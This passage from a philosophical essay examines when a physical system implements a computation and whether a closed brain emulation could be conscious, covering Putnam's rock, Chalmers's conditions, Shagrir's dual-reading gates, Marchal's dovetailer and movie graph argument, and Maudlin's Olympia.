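Putnam thought even this result was damaging to functionalism. Functionalists use differences in inner workings to distinguish two beings that behave alike but think differently. If anything that behaves correctly runs every program that would produce the behaviour, there are no such differences, and functionalism collapses into behaviourism.

A closed emulation doesn't even have behaviour to constrain it. It is an automaton without inputs, the kind Putnam's original theorem applies to. On the mapping account, the server and the rock therefore both run her morning with the orange, and both also run a morning on which she burns the toast. Every host runs every mind and world of suitable length, which is close to the dust theory. Most philosophers reject the mapping account for this reason, and attempts to replace it start with what the clock and the rock would have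 done in other circumstances.

### States that the run never reaches

Chalmers requires transitions to be reliable. A system in a state that stands for (2,1) has to go on to one that stands for (3,0), no matter how it got there. In the encyclopedia's example, a rock warming in the morning sun passes through temperatures that could stand for alternating 0s and 1s, but at one of those temperatures in the evening it might cool instead. Putnam had argued that each state of his rock determined the next. Chalmers replies that the argument also used information about everything that would strike the rock during the next interval, and that one can predict anything with that much information.

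This objection doesn't apply to a good clock, which goes from 12:01 to 12:02 whatever the weather. But the clock fails another of Chalmers's requirements, that a system must also have the right transitions for states it never visits. No reading of the clock stands for the room's two unvisited states, (3,1) and (0,0), so the clock reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states on one run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends only the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing its program.

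Deleting the two unused rows from the room's table would let the clock pass. But in the woman's case, the unused rows include what she would have done if the orange had been mouldy or the phone had rung. Deleting them would leave only a record of one morning. A functionalist who defines pain by what it would cause needs such rows.

Chalmers then shows that a system can meet his objections with just the clock and a *dial*, his term for any part that stays in whatever position it happens to be in. A dial with three positions is enough for the toy room.

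| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 | Dial at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | (1,1) | (3,1) | (0,0) |
| 12:01 | (2,1) | (3,0) | (0,1) |
| 12:02 | (3,0) | (2,0) | (1,1) |
| 12:03 | (2,0) | (1,0) | (2,1) |
| 12:04 | (1,0) | (0,1) | (3,0) |
| 12:05 | (0,1) | (1,1) | (2,0) |
| 12:06 | (1,1) | (2,1) | (1,0) |

The dial stays at 1 all day. If it had pointed to 2, the system would have started in (3,1) and gone on to (3,0), as the room's table requires. Every row of that table holds reliably, including the two that the run never uses. Chalmers proves that a clock and a dial will run any finite automaton that takes no inputs in this way. He suggests marks on a rock as a dial. Even a mind would not need too big a dial, because 300 light switches have $2^{300}$ joint positions, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

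Satisfying the counterfactuals isn't enough, because the clock and dial satisfy all of them and are obviously not running an emulated kitchen.

### Separate parts for separate variables

The clock succeeds because the table uses a single label for each state of the room, even though the room has a temperature and a controller and the rule specifies how each depends on both. Chalmers therefore proposes the *combinatorial-state automaton*, in which a state is a list of substates and the rule governs each one. A physical system runs such an automaton only if it has a separate part for each substate and those parts affect one another as the rule specifies.

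The clock and dial fail this requirement. Suppose an experimenter wants to switch the heating off while the temperature is 2, which means changing (2,1) to (2,0). With the three wires, she changes the voltage on the controller's wire, and the next temperature is 1 instead of 3. With the clock, she has to move the time forward from 12:01 to 12:03. No part of the clock is the controller, because the same reading supplies both values. She also can't use the clock for the temperature and the dial for the controller, because the controller's value has to change and the dial never moves.

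The list of substates for a brain in a kitchen would be enormous. It would cover every nerve cell and presumably every bit of peel, and each would need the right influence on its neighbours. Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that very few physical systems could have such a structure by chance, so on this account the server runs the woman but the rock doesn't.

Mallah argues in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that requiring the parts to be separate in space still allows false implementations, as Chalmers had pointed out. If every part of a system receives a copy of the information in all the other parts at each step, any one part contains enough to work out the whole state, and a suitable table can map that information to whatever value the rule requires. With two parts, the amount to store would double at each step, so this soon becomes impractical. Chalmers stopped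 there, but Mallah thinks a definition of computing shouldn't depend on a shortage of memory.

His own example works without copying. It uses a scale and eight weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are on the scale. Each weight stands for one binary digit, and a table marks every pointer position as "prime" or "not prime". A missing weight can stand for 1 instead of 0. If it does so in two suitable places, the empty scale represents 00010001, which is 17, and "computes" that 17 is prime. The weights are in different places and the counterfactuals all hold, since any other combination of weights would also give the right answer, but the arithmetic is all in the table.

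Mallah's remedy is to limit what you can infer from the physical variables behind a substate. First, you must not be able to work out the earlier values that produced the substate, except where its own present value already tells you. Second, you must not be able to work out the present values of the other substates. The controller wire passes both tests. If it is at 0, you can infer that the temperature was 2 or 3 one step earlier, but the 0 and the rule already imply that, and you can't tell the present temperature. If instead you get the controller's 0 from a clock showing 12:04, with the dial at 1, you also know that the temperature is 1 and was 2 a minute ago, so the clock fails both tests. The scale fails too, because you can read every digit from its pointer, and you should not be able to get the digits from the variables behind the answer "prime".

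Applied strictly, these rules exclude too much. The exact voltage on a real wire may depend slightly on its history, so Mallah suggests a variant that sorts a variable's values into non-overlapping ranges and tests only the information given by the range. He also makes an exception for position. If a single lit square moves around a chessboard, its row and column both depend on all 64 squares, which breaks the second rule. He still counts the row and column as independent, because shuffling the columns would leave the row unchanged. A model of a kitchen would need this exception if it represented an orange's position by lighting one cell in a grid.

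The amendments make the proposal look more like a definition adjusted to fit the examples than a discovery about computation. This isn't a fatal criticism, since we are surer that the scale can't test for primes than we are of any theory of implementation. But an unforeseen trick could require another amendment.

### Whether the clock does any of the work

Aaronson, who called Tegmark's hypothesis empty, replies to Putnam without defining implementation. He considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess under some matching of water states to board positions. To get a move out of the waterfall, you would need a program that translates the board position into a state of the water and the resulting state back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. If he is right,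 the translation program does all the computation needed to choose the move.

The toy room illustrates this. To read the temperature from the clock, you divide the number of minutes since noon by six and look up the remainder in a list, which is itself the room's run. The clock contributes a count that any program could keep for itself. For the woman, nobody could write the list without first computing her morning on some other machine. According to the encyclopedia, Jack Copeland objects to Putnam's mappings on similar grounds, because people construct them after they already know the computation.

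Decoding the server's memory into neurons and oranges is also laborious, but the same decoder works for every step, however long the woman lives. The clock's list, by contrast, needs a new entry for each new state of her kitchen.

One objection to Aaronson's test is that it concerns what a waterfall can do for somebody who wants to know a move, whereas nobody wants anything from a closed emulation. Any mind in the waterfall would be there whether or not outsiders could use it. Aaronson's supporters can answer that how much computation a translation requires is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on who wants the result. That seems right, and it gives a computationalist good reason to look for the woman in the machine that computed the list and not in the clock. It isn't a proof, because the conjecture concerns useful work and doesn't show that minds require it. The amount of computation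 a translation requires also varies by degree, so on this approach some hosts might be borderline.

On the mechanistic account, which the encyclopedia credits chiefly to Gualtiero Piccinini, a computing system is a mechanism whose components have functions and whose overall function is to process *vehicles*, such as strings of digits, by rules that ignore what the vehicles are made of. A rock doesn't compute, because its components have no functions. A stomach's components do have functions, but it doesn't compute either, because how it processes food depends on what the food is made of. A clock may well count as computing the time, but none of its parts has the function of storing the room's temperature.

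Piccinini's account comes closest to assigning each host a single definite computation, and it also allows for errors in running it. Suppose a fault in the server flips a bit and the orange vanishes from the woman's hand. On Piccinini's account, the server has run her computation incorrectly, whereas on Chalmers's causal account it has run a slightly different computation, perhaps one of a world in which oranges can vanish.

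A mechanist has to explain where functions come from. If they come from the engineers' intentions, then an atom-for-atom copy of the server that formed by accident would compute nothing, and a computationalist would have to say that it produced no mind. It is hard to believe that the woman's headache depends on whether the machine had a designer. A mechanist could look for a notion of function that depends only on how the system works now, but would then have to exclude the unwanted cases without appealing to the machine's history.

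### Whether somebody has to interpret it

John Searle drew a different conclusion from the same examples. He claimed that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, an early word processor, and inferred that a system computes only relative to an observer who treats it as computing. In *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, Schweizer (2012) separates the claim that any interpretation will do from the claim that a physical system never computes until somebody supplies an interpretation, even if the facts limit which ones they can supply.

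Ned Block's reply to Searle refutes the first claim, at least for a given set of physical states. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If you swap the labels 0 and 1, the same gate becomes an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. But no relabelling turns it into an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. An OR gate gives one output for three of the four possible input pairs and the other output for the fourth, while an exclusive-OR gate gives each output for two pairs, and relabelling doesn't change these counts.

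Schweizer accepts there may be limits, but he thinks two permissible readings are enough to establish the second claim. If the gate is as much an AND gate as an OR gate, there is no fact about which it is. He compares computers to tables. Whether something meets the criteria for being a table can be objective, but the criteria come from human practices. A kidney is different, he argues, because its effect on blood chemistry makes it a kidney, whereas nothing in physics makes five volts a 1.

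Mallah gives the best answer to this, which is that several descriptions of a thing can all be true without observers making them true. A ball can be both round and made of rubber, whichever property an observer mentions. In the same way, the gate runs AND under one mapping and OR under another, even when nobody is looking.

Schweizer also attacks Chalmers's conditions directly. When someone works through a Turing machine's steps with pencil and paper, none of the sketches of the tape causes the next, yet this is a standard example of computing. Chalmers can reply that the host includes the person as well as the paper, just as it included the child who moved the pegs. Schweizer anticipates this reply and says we have no hope of describing the person's behaviour by physical regularities that resemble the algorithm. But our ignorance of these regularities doesn't show that they don't exist,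 and a person who can be relied on to follow the table is at least a reliable system.

Schweizer's coin case is harder. Suppose the person tosses a coin before each step and follows the rule only on heads, and the coin comes up heads every time. Schweizer says they have carried out the computation, although nothing guaranteed that they would. He distinguishes performing a computation, which depends on what actually happens, from fully instantiating a formalism, which also depends on what would have happened if things had gone differently. Performing the computation seems to be enough for getting a sum right. It is less clear whether it is enough for having an experience, and Tim Maudlin's imaginary machine Olympia raises that question much more clearly.

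He also objects that no physical device gets every counterfactual right. A pocket calculator that takes six digits can't add a million to a million, so he asks how many unused inputs a device must be able to handle. The objection is fair for Turing machines, whose tapes have no limit, but it has less force against a closed emulation on a finite host, which is a finite automaton with a finite table. The toy room's table has eight rows, and three wires can satisfy all of them. Any wire can still break, but Chalmers allows for that because he requires the right transition in all, or perhaps most, circumstances.

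If Schweizer were right about observers, there would be no fact about what an unattended server was running. Two engineers could interpret it differently and neither would be mistaken. It would be absurd for the woman's headache to depend on their interpretations, and circular to explain observers by computation and computation by observers. Schweizer avoids both problems by giving up the computational view of consciousness. He thinks consciousness must depend on intrinsic physical properties of the brain. He still uses computation to help explain beliefs and desires, but only in systems that interact with the real world in many ways. Neither the rock nor the closed emulation meets that requirement.

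He has an argument for the intrinsic properties that doesn't depend on observers. Chips, gears and beer cans on a roll of toilet paper can all run the same program, and he says that they have nothing physical in common that could produce the same experience in each. Chalmers's account suggests that they could share the pattern in which their parts affect one another. That pattern is as much a fact about the gears as about the chips. But it is an abstract fact, and Schweizer would say that abstract facts can't produce an experience such as pain.

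### Two minds from one set of voltages

Even if we accept all of Chalmers's conditions, a host may run more than one mind. Shagrir describes a gate that responds to three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
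|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The first reading makes the device an AND gate and the second makes it an OR gate. A 1 means a higher voltage on both readings, so this is different from swapping the labels. Both readings also group neighbouring voltages together and hold reliably for every input, unlike in the case of Putnam's rock. According to the encyclopedia, Peter Godfrey-Smith wants the physical states that stand for one computational state to be similar to one another, and both readings would meet that condition too.

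Shagrir then describes another gate, which acts as AND on both readings. Four gates that alternate between the two kinds compute AND four times on one reading, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. With enough gates of suitable kinds, he argues, one could build a machine that runs two different complex automata at once. It could also be built to run two copies of the same mind in different states, so that one sees a red ball while the other sees a blue one. He admits he has no proof that both automata could be complex enough for minds, and he doesn't claim that ordinary hardware works like this.

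Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter might have two minds, and he compared it to a powerful computer running two AI programs. Shagrir finds the result more troubling, since the extra mind would be deluded about its situation and have no effect on anything. With a hardware body, we can tell which mind is which, because the arm's movements make sense on one reading and probably not on the other. A closed emulation has no arm, so nothing outside the machine would favour either reading. If the engineers built the woman's server from Shagrir's gates, she might be peeling her orange on one reading while somebody else was rowing across a lake on the other. The physical facts would still determine how many minds there were, which is a much more definite result than the claim that every rock runs every mind.

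Mallah's strict rules appear to exclude Shagrir's gate. On the first reading, you can infer from a low output voltage that both inputs were 0, but you can't infer this from the output's value of 0 alone. However, Mallah also introduced a variant of the rules so that ordinary hardware would still qualify. This variant would treat everything below 5 volts as a single range, which would make both readings legitimate again. Mallah expects one system to run many computations. He suggests that the number of independent implementations might determine how much weight each experience gets, though he regards the right way of counting them as an open question.

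Mallah's criteria, unlike Chalmers's, could be met by something that isn't physical. They concern structure and rules, and he allows one computation to run on another if we treat the underlying computation's rules as though they were physical laws. He adds that the criteria could be applied to mathematical structures like Tegmark's. The toy room's table, considered as pure mathematics, would then pass as easily as the three wires do. It would fail Chalmers's criteria, which require each state to cause the next, because a table of numbers doesn't cause anything. A computationalist who insists on a physical host has to defend this causal requirement. Someone who prefers to find minds in mathematics, as Marchal does, can drop it, but Mallah points out that they still need the condition on unvisited states. Without that condition, every abstract sequence that merely looks like a computation would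 count as one.

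## Can the physical activity be removed while the computation stays the same?

A computationalist who thinks the woman's mind needs the server has to say that her mind depends on what the server does. In the late 1980s, Bruno Marchal and the philosopher Tim Maudlin independently argued that computationalism is hard to reconcile with this claim. Each described a machine whose physical activity shrinks to almost nothing, although a computationalist apparently has to say that the experience continues. They disagreed about which of the two beliefs to give up.

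### Marchal's eight steps

*The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal 2004) takes up this question in the last step of a longer argument, whose first six steps are about teleportation. Marchal assumes that you would survive a correct digital replacement of your parts at some level of description, that any universal computer can emulate any other, and that the truths of arithmetic hold whether or not there is a physical universe. He doesn't defend these assumptions, because he only wants to know what follows from them.

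1. A machine in Brussels scans a traveller, destroys her body and sends the data to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds her. By assumption, she survives.
2. The data sit in Helsinki for a year before the machine rebuilds her. An outside observer would record the delay, but the diary she carries can't mention it.
3. Machines rebuild her in both Washington and Moscow. An outsider can predict everything that will happen, but she can't predict which city she will find herself in. Marchal gives each a probability of 1/2.
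4. The Moscow machine starts late. She can't notice the delay, so the probabilities stay the same.
5. The scanner leaves the original alive in Brussels, and a machine builds a copy in Amsterdam. This is a duplication in which one of the two "copies" has no delay, so the probabilities are again 1/2.
6. A computer emulates her and her surroundings, instead of a machine rebuilding her in flesh. If the emulation is detailed enough, she won't notice for some time, so this makes no difference to the probabilities either.

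The traveller in step 3 knows that both copies will exist, so she may have nothing to be uncertain about. Marchal needs only that our measure of expectation, whatever it is, be unaffected by delays and by whether a copy is flesh or emulated. It doesn't have to assign 1/2 to each copy.

### A program that runs every program

Step 7 introduces the *universal dovetailer*, a program that runs all possible programs. It can't run them one after another, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them all in advance. So it runs each a little at a time, for example by starting a new program in each round and carrying out one more step of every program already started.

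| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

The dovetailer reaches step 1,000 of program 1,000 in round 1,999, after slightly fewer than two million steps in total. If it runs forever, it reaches every step of every program. It also repeats every computation infinitely often, because you can always add useless instructions to a program without changing what it computes. These computations include the toy room, and the woman's kitchen if a program can compute it.

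Suppose the universe is large and long-lived enough to run the dovetailer forever, and the traveller is about to drop a pen. Her present state also occurs infinitely often in the dovetailer, with many different continuations. By the earlier steps, she cannot exclude any of them, however late they occur, so her expectations should depend on the proportions among them all. Marchal concludes that the laws of physics would have to be statistical facts about computations as they appear from inside. He says this holds even if her "generalised brain", meaning whatever a computer must emulate for her to survive, is the whole Milky Way.

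Nobody has worked out these proportions, so the objection from order applies here too. Marchal offers as evidence that the logic he derives for what a machine could be certain of shares an axiom with quantum logic. He leaves open whether this logic allows violations of Bell's inequality, a limit on correlations that quantum experiments exceed.

Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, argues that consciousness supervenes on some of the computations inside the dovetailer, but not on the dovetailer itself. The dovetailer contains every experience, so the difference between smelling an orange and smelling toast doesn't correspond to any difference in the dovetailer as a whole. He compares it to a classroom, where Alice's experience can't change unless something in the room changes, but the room doesn't determine whether we are asking about Alice or Bob.

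An easy way to avoid the conclusion of step 7 is to say that the universe is too small. There are about $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits, so a program of a million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph, could have to wait for $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ others to start. Standish says the universe might reach heat death before the dovetailer started any conscious program. In that case, the only minds are those that particular brains and servers support, and step 7 doesn't undermine physics. Marchal finds this reply ad hoc but admits that it is logically possible. Step 8, the movie graph argument, is meant to make the reply useless. Marchal (2015) told a critic on the Everything List that this step doesn't logically need the other seven, so someone who distrusts teleportation still has to deal with it.

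### From a working brain to a film of one

*MGA 1* (Marchal 2008) begins with Alice, who has an artificial brain made of logic gates. During a mathematics exam, one gate fails to send its signal. By a very unlikely coincidence, a particle from a distant cosmic explosion hits the next gate at that moment and has the same effect as the missing signal. More gates fail, and eventually all of them do, but particles always arrive in the right places at the right times. Alice passes the exam and later remembers thinking that the problem was easy.

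Marchal thinks that a computationalist who also believes experience depends on physical activity has to say that she never stopped having experiences. A gate's response depends only on the signal it receives, not on where the signal came from. If every gate does what it would have done anyway, it is hard to see why her experience should disappear at the 24th failure or the 4,567th.

Jason Resch was not sure. He imagined the gates scattered across a field, unconnected, each set off on schedule by a chance cosmic ray. He didn't think the field would be conscious. Marchal replied that if a traveller can survive as data, it can't matter whether the data came from a scan or a random process. Resch answered that the data can restore a conscious person but aren't conscious in transit. This seems right, so teleportation doesn't settle Alice's case. Her gates never affect one another during the exam,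 while the traveller's do once she has been rebuilt.

In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) replaces the luck with a film. Alice is now dreaming, so her brain has almost no input or output. Marchal says anyone who thinks a mind needs a world can add the relevant surroundings to the circuit, which would make it a closed emulation. Engineers lay the gates flat between two glass plates, with beams of light for wires, and film the circuit during the dream. Later they restart it from the same state. Some gates fail, but the engineers project the film onto the circuit so that light from the film supplies the missing signals. If all the gates fail, the film supplies all the signals.

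The toy room can be replayed in a similar way. On the first run, three wires compute the room from (1,1), and a recorder stores their voltages in each of the six states. On the second run, the controller's circuit is disconnected and the recording supplies its wire with 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, while the temperature is still computed. On the third run, the recording supplies all three wires. The wires go through the same six states in the same order on all three runs. Their states would differ only if someone interfered, for instance by forcing the temperature from 3 to 0 in the third state.

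| State | Any run, left alone | Forced, all computed | Forced, controller replayed | Forced, all replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| 2 | (2,1) | (2,1) | (2,1) | (2,1) |
| 3 | (3,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 4 | (2,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | (2,0) |
| 5 | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| 6 | (0,1) | (2,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) |

When everything is computed, the heating comes on in the next state because the room is cold. When the controller is replayed, the heating comes on two states later, only because the recording has a 1 for that state. When everything is replayed, the temperature jumps from 0 to 2, which violates the room's rule.

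Kory Heath suggested a similar test with Conway's Game of Life. A computer runs a Life world that contains conscious creatures and stores the result. It then runs the world again, but applies the rule to only half the cells and copies the rest from storage. Heath thought that a fully computed world would have conscious creatures and a fully copied one would not, but he didn't know what to say about a creature with half its brain computed and half copied. Brent Meeker replied that cells in a Life program never act directly on their neighbours, because the processor sets each cell. But the processor has to read the neighbouring cells to apply the rule, so the new value depends on them in a way that a value copied from storage does not.

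### Removing the film

Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, then argues that the experience can't depend on the film either. He starts from the principle that you can remove any part a system doesn't need for what it is doing. If someone's work only ever uses 990 of his computer's 1,000 processors, he can throw the other ten away. Marchal applies this principle to the screen and then to the film. A hole in the film leaves a hole in the picture, but he says that everything entering and leaving the hole stays the same for this one dream. We can then enlarge the hole until the whole film is gone, and it is implausible that Alice's dream depends on an empty projector.

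In a shorter argument, Marchal imagines the frames laid out beside a railway line with a lamp behind each, so that passengers on a passing train see the film at normal speed. The dream shouldn't need an audience, so the passengers can be removed, and then so can the train and the lamps. That leaves a row of pictures in which nothing happens. Marchal takes this as a contradiction, since the experience was supposed to depend on physical activity.

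These last stages are weaker than the earlier ones. The ten spare processors are idle, but Alice's gates light up when the film strikes them. If her experience depends on that activity, the principle about unused parts doesn't allow us to remove the gates. Heath had asked whether the film was supposed to set off working machinery or could just as well be projected somewhere else. A materialist should ask the same thing, and say that the argument fails when the screen is removed. The railway version fails for a similar reason, because its row of pictures changes nothing, while a projected film changes the gates from moment to moment.

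Abram Demski objected that once the frames are beside the track, no ordinary relation in time connects one moment of Alice's dream with the next. Some other relation would have to take its place, and every candidate he could think of seemed arbitrary. Meeker thought the mistake was to cut a process into frozen moments and assume that nothing gets lost. If he is right, a complete set of frames is still not a dream, because the frames don't produce one another, just as the stored states on Tegmark's memory stick don't.

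A computationalist can also object to the earlier stage, in which the film sets the state of every gate. The fully replayed circuit goes through the right states but would not respond correctly if anything changed. By Chalmers's standards, it no longer runs Alice's program, much as the clock on the wall never ran the toy room. Her experience could then fade as more gates stop affecting one another, rather than ending at a particular gate.

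Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) makes essentially this reply to a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which people cut the connections between a brain's neurons, stimulate each neuron on schedule and scatter them across the universe. Maudlin says the neurons no longer run the original program, because neuron B would have fired even if neuron A had not. He designed his own machine to rule out this reply. Marchal recommends Maudlin's method to anyone who objects that the film can't handle counterfactuals.

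### Olympia

Maudlin starts with an ordinary computer, Klara, running a program that, according to computationalism, produces an experience such as a toothache. Klara is a Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs, each full for 1 or empty for 0. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, to produce the same toothache with as little activity as possible.

He arranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts a trough at both places and joins them with a pipe, so they always hold the same value. A mechanical arm then travels along the row once, from left to right. It fills or empties the troughs exactly as Klara would have, but without detecting their contents. If the troughs had started with different contents, the arm would have done the wrong thing.

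Maudlin therefore puts a float in each trough and attaches it by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block between the gears holds each spare in the state Klara would be in at that point. As the arm passes, it releases the float, which moves only if the water is not at the expected level. If the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the spare takes over and the arm stops. Olympia now does what Klara's program requires, whatever is in the troughs.

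On the toothache run, however, none of the floats moves. The spares stand still, and nothing passes along the chains. The only parts operating are an arm with a hose and some latches.

We can do the same to the toy room by playing the recording through all three wires and attaching a sensor to each of the six states. If a state differs from the recording, the sensor starts a spare room from the actual state and disconnects the recording. If someone forces the temperature from 3 to 0, a spare room starts from (0,0) and continues to (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1), just as the computed room did. If nobody interferes, the sensors and spares do nothing, and the wires replay the recording.

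Maudlin argues that the following claims can't all be true:

- Running the right program on the right tape is sufficient for having the toothache.
- A system can have the toothache only if it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.
- What a system experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity taking place at that time.

By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache. Without the spares, the arm isn't computing anything of interest, so by the second claim it has no toothache. But the physical activity is the same with or without the spares, so the third claim implies that there is a toothache in both cases or in neither.

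Maudlin gives up the first claim. He still allows that a brain made of silicon, or even of water pipes, could be conscious, and that running a program of some kind may be necessary for having a mind. He also considers his conclusion faithful to functionalism, since functionalists care about the causes of behaviour and the idle copies of Klara don't cause anything the arm does. Marchal keeps the first claim and gives up the third. He described the difference this way in a 2015 message to the same discussion, saying that both arguments reveal the same incompatibility (Marchal, 2015). In *The Amoeba's Secret* (Marchal, 2023), he accepts that a convinced materialist can treat his result as a reason to reject computationalism, and he keeps his own opinion private.

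### Whether the idle parts matter

An obvious reply is that the machines with and without spares differ physically, because what Olympia would do in other circumstances is a physical fact about it. Maudlin agrees, but denies that their *activity* differs. He imagines a pinball table on which the ball always takes the same path. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes where it would have gone if launched differently, but doesn't change its actual path or a physicist's explanation of that path.

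He gives two more examples in case the amount of machinery is misleading us. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare, without touching them. The spares would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should stop. In the second, the chains slowly rust from one run to the next. When they become too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache should stop, although nothing unusual happens at that moment. The same problem arises for brains. If two recordings showed exactly the same neurons firing in the same pattern, a computationalist would have to wonder whether a cut in some unused connection had made the person unconscious.

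These examples show that a system can lose its counterfactual behaviour without any change in its activity, but they don't prove that experience depends on activity alone. Maudlin supports that claim by pointing out that experiences happen at definite times, and that an object can't easily affect what happens in a system it doesn't interact with. However, some things that happen at definite times do depend on idle parts. A smoke alarm can protect a house from noon until one without making a sound. If its siren had been disconnected, the house would have been unprotected for that hour, even if there was no smoke and nothing in the alarm behaved differently. A computationalist can say that having a toothache also depends on idle parts.

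The reply is coherent, but I don't expect many people to find it comfortable, because a toothache seems to be something going on, not just a readiness to do something else. A computationalist can soften it a little by saying that the toothache fades gradually as someone adds the pieces of metal one by one, but it would still fade while everything that was moving kept moving in the same way.

A machine could meet Chalmers's requirement of separate parts and still only play recordings on an undisturbed run. Olympia doesn't meet the requirement, because its arm has a single position that stands for the machine's entire internal state, whereas a brain's state consists of the states of many parts. But an engineer could give every artificial neuron its own recording, sensors and spare. The toy room would then have one player for the temperature and another for the controller. Each would be ready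 to start computing if the other's value were unexpected, so the separate parts would respond correctly to one another.

Standish mentions a more promising objection by Colin Klein, who classifies Olympia as an *oracle machine*, a computer that can get some answers from a source outside its own program, in this case the results of an earlier computation. Klein argues that this shouldn't count as the kind of computation that consciousness could depend on. Someone does have to work out Klara's run before anyone can arrange the troughs, just as someone has to compute the woman's morning before the clock can "run" it.

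This objection puts the consciousness, if there is any, in Klara's original run, which seems right. But Olympia responds correctly to every change in the troughs, so if it isn't computing in the relevant sense, then computing requires more than correct responses. The machine also has to work out its states as it goes along. That is a requirement on its actual activity, and a computationalist who adopts it has moved some way towards Maudlin's position.

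### Whether a recording could be conscious

The alternative is to accept that the film, or the arm without any spares, is conscious. Kellett (2015) replied to Marchal that the film, the projector and the damaged circuit are all physical. If they preserve Alice's experience, they are doing what any artificial brain does, and removing them would remove the experience. So Marchal's argument shows only that a film can replace a brain for the length of one dream, not that physical things are unnecessary.

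Standish agreed that a conscious film is not obviously absurd, and said that in the chance case "the intuition pump has simply run dry". We have no experience of recordings detailed enough to set off every gate in a brain, so our confidence that they feel nothing may have very little basis. Stathis Papaioannou had earlier asked Heath what observation or logical contradiction would rule out consciousness in a looked-up world. Resch answered that stored bits have no meaning of their own, because there are infinitely many ways to interpret them, whereas a running program's rules give its bits meaning. Papaioannou objected that an alien could also interpret an English sentence in infinitely many ways.

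Distrusting our intuitions is a fair response to Marchal but a weaker one to Maudlin. Maudlin explicitly refuses to rely on such intuitions and says that, for all he knows, troughs and hoses could have toothaches, although Standish says he tacitly assumes that Olympia is too simple to be conscious. Maudlin excludes the arm because what it does doesn't depend on what is in the troughs, so it isn't processing information. If something that processes no information can support a toothache, it is hard to see what computation has to do with toothaches. A computationalist who accepts that recordings can be conscious therefore has to say what is special about a recording of a brain. One possible answer is that the film's pattern of light corresponds to the gates by one fixed rule, unlike interpretations of the clock. This would exclude the dust theory, but computationalism would then be a theory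 about patterns of activity rather than running programs.

Standish instead prefers the view that replaying a recording doesn't create another experience. Alice had her dream when the circuit first computed it, and playing the film adds nothing, even though the replay is physically similar, just as a dream doesn't have to be filmed to occur. Standish sees a difficulty if the "recording" arises by chance and there was no original, as in Marchal's cosmic explosion. Either Alice feels something during the exam, in which case a pattern with no computation behind it can be conscious, or two brains whose gates do exactly the same things can differ in whether they are conscious.

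### Other branches of a multiverse

Standish also considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. If that interpretation is right, the troughs have different contents in other branches, and the spare Klaras run there. Noise would sometimes cause errors even in a program without inputs, so its unused states would also occur in some branch. The spares are therefore not inert across the branches as a whole.

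He doesn't think this saves the idea of an ordinary physical world. If the multiverse contains every possible human experience, he considers it large enough for step 7, and Marchal's conclusion about physics follows from that step instead. So computationalism would lead to the same conclusion whether the universe was large or small.

Neither part of this is convincing. The Klaras running in other branches don't affect the arm in this one, so they are as isolated from it as the untouched pieces of metal were. If idle machinery in the same room can't contribute to a toothache, moving machinery in another branch shouldn't either. A quantum multiverse also isn't a dovetailer, because even if it contained every human experience, quantum laws would determine how common each one was. Step 7 requires proportions that come from computation alone, whatever the physical laws are.

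Standish suggests that Olympia could also be avoided if a mind needs inputs from an environment that no program could compute. He says dreams don't count against this, because noise in the brain supplies random data. On this view, the woman in her closed kitchen would not be conscious. But in one finite morning her brain could use only a finite amount of noise. The engineers could write those values into her program in advance, and it would go through the same states without any input. It would be surprising if this made her unconscious.

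### From idle parts to no machine

Even if Marchal is right that experience doesn't depend on physical activity alone, it might still need something physical. The piece of metal between the gears is inactive, but it is a physical object, and adding it changes the machine's physical condition. So it can still be true that every mental difference requires a physical one, which is all that supervenience on matter originally required. Marchal's conclusion rules out only Maudlin's stronger claim, that experience depends solely on the physical activity happening at the time. The woman's mind could depend on the whole server, including circuits that her program never uses that morning.

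Marchal goes further because he thinks experience has to belong to a type of computation, which fixes all the counterfactuals at once. Arithmetic contains truths about every program, including the dovetailer, so he no longer needs a physical universe to run it. But his assumption about arithmetic seems too weak to support this step. Like ordinary Platonism about programs, it doesn't imply that anything happens in the programs, and Marchal himself distinguishes it from the stronger claim that only numbers and their relations exist.

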